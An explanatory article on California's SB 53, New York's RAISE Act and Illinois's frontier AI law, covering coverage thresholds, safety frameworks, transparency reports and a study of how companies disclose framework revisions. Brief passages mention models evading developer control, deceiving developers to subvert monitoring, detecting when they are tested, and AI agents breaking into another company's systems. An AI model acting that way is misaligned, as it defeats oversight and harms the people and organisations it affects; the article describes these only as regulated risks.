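# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: compulsory safety disclosure by AI developers to state governments

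## Voluntary federal testing and the passage of the two state laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are American state laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain dangerous incidents to a state office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI.

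Both laws respond to governments' dependence on AI developers for information about their models. The company that trains a model is the first to test it and often the first to use it, and outsiders learn what the tests found only if the company tells them. A government needs this information to prepare for AI-assisted attacks or to judge whether it needs new rules. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared the situation to that of tobacco, where the suppression of independent research weakened state efforts to protect consumers. They were careful not to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

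When a government only asks for safety information, the company chooses what to hand over and when, and it can stop without penalty. A disclosure statute fixes the contents and the deadline, and a company that stays silent or misleads risks a penalty. By 2025 the leading developers already published safety policies voluntarily. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the act, opens with legislative findings that include the complaint that not all developers reported consistently or in sufficient detail. Another worry was that developers would stop disclosing voluntarily once it put them at a competitive disadvantage. A weakness of compulsory disclosure is that a developer need only supply what the drafters thought to list.

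The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the federal government, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers.

### The terms the two laws share

The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of its definitions from California's law. A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. A **frontier developer** is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. The heavier duties apply only to a **large frontier developer**, which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

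**Catastrophic risk** means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, carried out without meaningful human oversight
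- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Developers disclose most of the information in three documents. The **safety framework**, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, describes how a large frontier developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A **transparency report** accompanies the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. An **internal-use summary**, sent to the state in confidence, covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models. This summary goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and to DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, in New York.

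Developers must also report any **critical safety incident**, a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), alters them or removes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
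- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last can occur without anyone having come to harm.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. It passed the Legislature in August 2024 and covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis, describes what the earlier bill contained. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not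 have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set the auditing standards. Operators of computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. For a repeat offence, it could have reached 30%.

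Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, Wiener told Mission Local (2026) that the bill would have covered the incident, while two of the eight members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it.

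Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to its scope. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law aimed only at expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he accepted that California might act without the federal government, provided it relied on evidence.

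Newsom did not maintain his objection to the scope of SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after vetoing that bill, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so its heavier duties apply to even fewer companies. The two bills differ mainly in what they require covered companies to do. SB 1047's prescriptive duties therefore seem to have been the larger obstacle, although Newsom did not quite put it that way.

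### "Trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its California Report, published on 17 June 2025, did not endorse any particular bill.

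Evidence about the gravest risks was partial, and experts interpreted it very differently, so acting early might produce useless rules while waiting might mean acting too late. Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed starting with policies that produce evidence: published information about models and safety practices, and a system for reporting harm after release. This is the "trust" half of their approach, since it relies on what the industry knows. For the other half, they cited energy companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally, and concluded that somebody independent has to check what companies claim. They therefore supported outside evaluation and whistleblower protections.

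They also reported that the evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI had rated its own models a medium risk in weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. There were also signs that models could often detect when they were being tested, in which case tests might understate the danger. Much of this evidence came from documents that the companies had chosen to publish, which lends some support to the case for making publication compulsory.

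Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was intended to put the report's recommendations into law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made to meet opposition removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, but would give the state confidential summaries. The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors while keeping it for employees.

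The loss of the audits matters most because they were the bill's main means of independent verification. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. Much of the verification therefore depends on whistleblower protections for employees and the ban on materially false statements.

Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure where SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates", and said that the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also argued that without a legal minimum, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals.

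The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, asked for 60 days to correct violations, and warned that sending summaries to Cal OES every three months would attract hackers and foreign adversaries. They also noted that the California Report had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small entity with an influential model. This last point has some merit, and the Legislature partly conceded it, finding that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be needed.

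The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Hochul soon used it as a model for New York's RAISE Act.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025, three months before California finished work on SB 53. Bores had originally wanted to require developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, refrain from firing employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The review and the employee protections had been dropped by the time of the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE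 Act)* (2026). Bores's office reasoned that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in the employee provisions. The bill that passed was still tougher than SB 53, chiefly because it regulated what a developer could release.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. Lapowsky revealed in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an …* that Hochul proposed in December to use one to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with the wording of SB 53. Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The sponsors had regarded California's law as a minimum, City & State (2025)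 reported, and they negotiated some stronger provisions back in.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws, seeking preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the act's alignment with California as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Bores accused "AI oligarchs" of trying to buy statehouses, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. The legislature finished work on the amendment, S 8828, on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

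The table compares the June 2025 bill, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the current law.

| Subject | Original RAISE Act | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Safeguards | Developer must implement appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Developer must follow its own published framework |
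| Test records | Kept in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | No equivalent duty |
| Incidents to report | Include theft of weights, unauthorised use and critical failure of controls, if they show increased risk | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Smaller models distilled from (trained on the outputs of) frontier models | Covered if computing cost exceeds $5 million | Not covered separately |
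| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul had a point about the ban, because the original bill never defined "unreasonable risk" and a company deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess how a court would interpret it. But the rewrite also changed specific provisions, such as the requirement to keep test results for five years after a model's withdrawal and the $10 million penalty, so vagueness cannot explain all of it. Under the final law, the developer decides in its own framework which risks are acceptable. It may release a model that it considers dangerous without breaching the RAISE Act, as long as the framework allows the release and the developer makes the disclosures honestly.

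In some ways, the final RAISE Act gives the state more information than the original bill would have. It adds requirements for a transparency report on each new frontier model and for regular internal-use summaries. It also lowers the threshold for catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Its differences from California's law reflect the sponsors' bargaining. New York developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. Large developers must also file ownership details and pay for the office that oversees them, and that office can write further rules.

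### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois has since become the third state to adopt the model, and it restored the audit requirement that the other two dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act uses the same thresholds as California and New York, and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must also hire an independent auditor each year. Under the version that the Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier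 AI Safety Law* (2026) lists other additions, including quarterly summaries of employees' warnings for a developer's officers and directors. The technology lobby opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditor checks only whether a developer has met the act's requirements and followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

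## Deciding which companies are covered and registering them

Neither California nor New York notifies companies that its law covers them. Each developer decides for itself whether it meets the definitions, using figures that outsiders mostly cannot see.

### The computing test

The laws apply only to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather isn't covered, however much computing power went into it.

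The developer then adds up the operations used in training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task) and any other material modification. Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four more when the training software works out how to adjust it.

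Suppose that a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

That is 60% of the threshold, so the model is not a frontier model. If the company later trains it further using 5 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. By the same formula, that means training on about 17 trillion more tokens, so a light round of fine-tuning would not be enough.

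The definition of a frontier developer also counts computing power that a company intends to use. A company that plans both stages from the start is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training. If it decides on the second stage only later, it becomes a frontier developer when that stage begins.

Coverage is harder to determine when two companies contribute to one model. Suppose the first company releases its 6 × 10^25 model for anyone to download, and a second company does the further training. The finished model exceeds 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that much itself. On the most natural reading of the definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53, which New York shares, the finished model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer. The same wording does not cover a small business that adapts another company's frontier model for its own customers.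 SB 53 lacks the separate threshold that SB 1047 had for large modifications. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

### Revenue and the connection to the state

The $500 million revenue test for a large frontier developer includes the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any line of business counts, so a small AI laboratory inside a big retail group would meet the test from the start. An independent company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

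New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). This test is easy to meet, since a model sold over the internet will almost certainly operate there. SB 53 has no geographical test, so whether it applies to a company without a Californian office depends on general rules about how far a state's law can reach.

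The duties then divide as follows.

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety employees who report dangers (California only) | Every frontier developer |
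| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send internal-use summaries to the state | Large frontier developers |
| Give safety employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings (California only) | Large frontier developers |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee (New York only) | Large frontier developers |

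The revenue test determines which developers can face civil penalties, because both laws impose them only on large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty under either act. Smaller developers also do not have to mention any dangers in their transparency reports.

### New York's disclosure statement

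New York forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of DIGIT, the office that administers the act. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- its major owners
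- three people who will answer questions from government

A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only an owner with at least 50%, and many will have no such owner. DIGIT can ask for further information. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

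The act does not set the amount of the fee. It divides DIGIT's direct and indirect costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", without specifying whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. The Department of Financial Services, which includes DIGIT, took a similar approach when it proposed charging cryptocurrency companies for their own supervision. It gave no figures and based the charges on its total operating expenses, as Blockworks reported in *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*.

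New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, to register. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company that fails to file $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fee. The same daily penalty applies to a company that leaves false information uncorrected. Penalties for a full year without filing would total $365,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

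The fines of up to $1 million that Chip Dispatch linked to registration come from a different section of the act, which lets the attorney general sue. But that section covers failure to transmit a required document, so it may well extend to the disclosure statement. A state spokesperson would not give details of what would happen to companies that did not register. The ban on operating without a statement looks far more serious than the daily penalty, but the act sets out no procedure for suspending a developer that ignores the ban.

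California keeps no register, so if a company sends Cal OES nothing, officials cannot tell whether it has missed a deadline or was never subject to the law. New York must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a rival, a journalist or an employee can notice a missing name. But a developer that estimates its training compute at just under 10^26 operations has no reason to register, and DIGIT would need information from outside the list to challenge that estimate.

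### Who escapes

The largest gap in coverage is for models that are highly capable but cheap to train. Maldonado argued in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can use distillation or pruning (cutting out less useful parts) to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York dropped its provision on distilled models when it rewrote the RAISE Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that amendments to SB 53 removed foundation models below the computing threshold from the bill's scope.

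Even a large frontier developer probably doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a small model distilled from its best one, because the duty applies only to frontier models. California encourages but does not require the developer to report critical safety incidents involving its foundation models that aren't frontier models.

A new company can avoid the heavier duties while it has little or no revenue, even if it raises billions of dollars from investors and spends them on training. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to write a safety framework. New York's earlier test would have suited this case better. It was based on spending on computing power, and the 2026 amendment replaced it with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

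New York's law may well apply to foreign developers of downloadable models, but it could be hard to enforce against them. If a Chinese company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and a business in Manhattan runs it on its own computers, the model is operating in New York. But the developer may have no staff or assets in the United States, and people can keep downloading the model whatever a court orders. The Manhattan business does not have to produce a safety framework or transparency report because it did not train the model.

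Some foreign models may not reach the threshold anyway. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) counted seven frontier models, including DeepSeek V4 from China and Mistral Large 3 from France, and reported that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10^26 operations. A model can evidently be among the world's best without anyone being sure that it meets the legal definition.

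The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they are doing academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. SB 53 has no equivalent exemption, but that would matter only for a university with computing power on the scale of a leading company's.

### Are these the right thresholds?

A great practical advantage of a computing threshold is that a company can estimate its computing use before training begins, whereas it can find out what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. Computing on this scale is expensive, so the threshold also excludes most small companies. LawAI, a legal research organisation that commented on the draft California Report, called computing thresholds "an excellent initial filter", but recommended combining them with exemptions and capability tests. It conceded that models do not change character on passing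 "some talismanic number", but pointed out that governments set numerical limits in every other field and that these work well enough.

Maldonado found no strong technical basis for setting the threshold at this level. It comes from a 2023 federal executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado expects the definition to cover many models that pose no catastrophic risk and miss dangerous ones that were trained with less computing power.

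The worry about covering too much seems overstated. Epoch AI's projection counts models, and one company may release many. Companies below the revenue threshold only have to produce a short report and meet a few other requirements, while the large ones already publish most of what the laws require. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* treated the limited coverage as a strength, as long as California keeps the definition up to date.

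Missing dangerous models is the more serious fault, and it will probably get worse. As training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, which *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) identified as a threat to any fixed threshold. Progress has also come increasingly from work done after the initial training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that this makes the field more diffuse and complex to regulate. The state laws partly address this by counting the computing power used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but they do not count what a finished model uses to work through each question, which can also improve its answers.

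Revenue has the opposite strengths. Accountants can check it, and it gives a rough idea of whether a company can afford a compliance department. But it is a poor guide to danger, since a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has few customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a good case for regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, instead of individual models. A company then cannot escape oversight by building a more efficient model. American regulators already take this approach in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. The state laws adopt only part of this idea. Revenue matters only once a company has met the computing threshold, so a very rich company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would have no obligations.

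### How the thresholds can change

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also align the definitions with any federal one, so far as that serves the act's purposes.

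These criteria conflict. A threshold based on tested capability would track danger more closely, but a company could not be sure whether it was covered until it had built the model. The amount of computing used in training is easier to predict, but outsiders can rarely verify it. LawAI's combination of a computing filter and capability tests seems the best compromise, although it would give developers less certainty than they have now.

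The department can only recommend changes to the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum explained that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change them by regulation, but the final law requires the Legislature to adopt any change. The European Union has more flexibility. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can amend the threshold itself, and regulators can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, a power that Sexton noted the American states lack.

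In New York, DIGIT must include any recommended changes to the act in an annual report starting in 2028. New York's definitions do not change when California amends its own. If California lowered its computing threshold, a company could become a frontier developer there without being covered by New York's law.

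## Publishing a safety framework and a report on each new model

A large frontier developer must publish one safety framework covering all its frontier models and a separate transparency report for each new model. In the first year of California's law, a watchdog has already accused two companies of neglecting these duties.

### What a framework must describe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects. The developer must describe how it approaches:

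- building national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice into the framework
- setting the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
- choosing safeguards in light of the test results
- reviewing the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
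- revising the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- recognising critical safety incidents and responding to them
- making sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight

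The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the statute sets no minimum for any of them, which is the law's central limit. A company could meet the requirement on outside assessment by truthfully saying that it rarely uses it. It also chooses its own danger thresholds. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods belong in a framework, but it requires the company to follow whatever it has written. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticised the law for making companies explain what they are doing without requiring them to prove that it works.

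This design is reasonable because experts still disagree about which tests predict a catastrophe, and a test written into statute in 2025 could have been obsolete by the time the law took effect. But the design also gives companies an incentive to be vague. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing runs much less risk of visibly breaking its promise than one that promises to have ten outside biologists test every model.

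The developer must write the framework, implement it, comply with it and post it prominently on its website. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it where appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", and nobody has to approve the justification.

The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it does not have to warn anyone in advance. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be checking the release against a rule that no longer applied.

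### The transparency report

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to evaluate it or help develop it does not count. A company can therefore send a model to outside testers without publishing a report, and it never has to publish one for a model it keeps for its own use, however capable the model is. The state instead receives confidential summaries about internal use.

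Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. All of this would fit on one page. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
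- anything else it did to fulfil the framework for this model

The developer can include this information in a longer document, such as the system card that leading companies already publish when they release a model. OpenAI, for example, published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and updated it on three later dates that month, correcting the figures for a set of health tests and adding appendices on other products. SB 53 sets no schedule for such updates and requires a new report only when the developer deploys a new model or substantially modifies an old one. The developer's framework explains how the developer decides what counts as substantial.

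The framework also determines how much the report has to contain, because the report's summaries cover only assessments made under the framework. If the framework provides for three tests, the company can run a fourth and leave an unfavorable result out of the summaries, as long as the omission does not make its public statements misleading.

### Redactions and false statements

A developer may remove information from either document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full text for five years.

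Suppose testers find that a model can help a novice past one obstacle in growing a dangerous virus. The developer could report that the model gives meaningful help, withhold the name of the obstacle and explain that it did so for public safety. No official checks the redaction before publication, and the statute does not require the developer to send the state an unredacted copy. But under the five-year rule, the full text should still exist if an investigator later demands it.

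SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must also not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the published documents, so it should also cover blog posts and interviews with executives.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not cover an absurd claim the developer sincerely believed or a plausible one it knew to be wrong.

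### The audit that the Legislature removed

The ban on false statements deters lying only if someone might discover the lie. Starting in 2030, independent audits would have helped uncover lies, but the Legislature dropped the audit requirement from SB 53. *SB 53 FAQs*, written while the requirement was still in the bill, listed annual reports from external auditors as one of three ways the attorney general would monitor compliance.

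Without an auditor, outsiders can check whether a new model has a transparency report and whether the report mentions the tests the company promised in its framework. They usually cannot find out whether the company ran those tests competently, whether the summary matches the results, or whether anyone reviewed the results before release. An auditor with access to the company's records could check all of these.

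Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues this point by citing the California Report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". Removing the audit requirement has made no practical difference yet, since the first audit would have been more than three years away. But it leaves California with no start date for independent checks, whereas Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

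Developers can still commission outside checks voluntarily, and their frameworks give some idea of how firmly they intend to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would allow it to release a model without consulting any. Anthropic has gone further, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which credited it with commitments to third-party audits. OpenAI now seems to want the law to require more than its own framework does. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had called for rules that go beyond reporting.

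### What developers have published since January 2026

The leading companies have responded to the legal deadlines by publishing fuller safety frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all done so. It thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute gave no company more than a C+ for its overall safety practices, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* noted.

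OpenAI and Anthropic each maintain two safety frameworks. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy and written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53.

The duty to comply applies to the framework that the statute requires, but a company can make its boldest promises in the voluntary document and more cautious ones in the legal document. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers cases where its practices go beyond legal requirements. If it broke a promise that appeared only there, it could argue that it had not breached SB 53, though falsely claiming to have kept the promise would still violate the ban on misleading statements. The attorney general could answer that OpenAI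 itself says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The statute does not settle whether the duty to comply covers such a promise.

As written, OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal frameworks have almost identical requirements for publishing changes. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days that records material updates and the reasons for them. It will also present those updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Anthropic also promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026).

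Anthropic has since kept its promise. By July 2026, its changelog listed the changes across four versions of its compliance framework. But Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changelog against the original texts. This probably satisfies SB 53, which requires developers to publish the new version but not to keep the old one online. OpenAI does not promise to keep old versions available either.

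#### How much of a revision readers learn about

Zhu's study is the most systematic test so far of whether the duty to justify changes works. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety policies of twelve developers and compared successive versions, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own announcement or changelog would learn of the change.

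Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Companies left 118 of these out entirely. For another 134, they mentioned the general subject without revealing what had changed or in which direction. Together these make up the 64% of material changes that a reader could not properly identify:

(118 + 134) / 392 = 0.64

Companies were also less open about loosening their commitments than about tightening them. Readers could not identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, one Google DeepMind threshold had been a model "substantially accelerating" AI research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, such as by doubling them. The revised threshold referred only to "historical rates" and dropped the example. The company's announcement described its capability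 levels as "sharpened".

Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to just under half if the 173 entirely new commitments are also counted as changes.

Most of the documents in the study are the companies' voluntary policies, so the 64% is not a rate of lawbreaking. The figure is also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, only Zhu checked it by hand, and the models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. When two other Claude models independently coded a sample, their figures were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. Only a much larger error would overturn the finding that companies leave a great deal out.

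There is no sign that SB 53 has made changes to frameworks easier to identify. Readers could not identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions that companies completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but Zhu identified a plausible reason why it might have little. A company can adequately justify revising its framework without listing what it changed. Anthropic's largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy came with a long explanation, yet readers could not identify 58 of its 86 material changes.

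Zhu proposed requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. This improvement would take little work, since the developer already has the old and new versions. Even a marked-up copy would help considerably. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

xAI gave no account at all of any of its four revisions. The latest, from June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. If this document is also the company's framework under SB 53, the lack of a justification looks like a breach. Zhu did not make that accusation.

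SpaceXAI, which now develops xAI's Grok models, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a transparency report. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that this may have broken California law, according to the Center for AI Safety. The accusation is comparatively easy to check because it depends on whether a report was online when the model was released. The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI are harder to judge because they depend on what OpenAI had promised.

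### GPT-5.3-Codex

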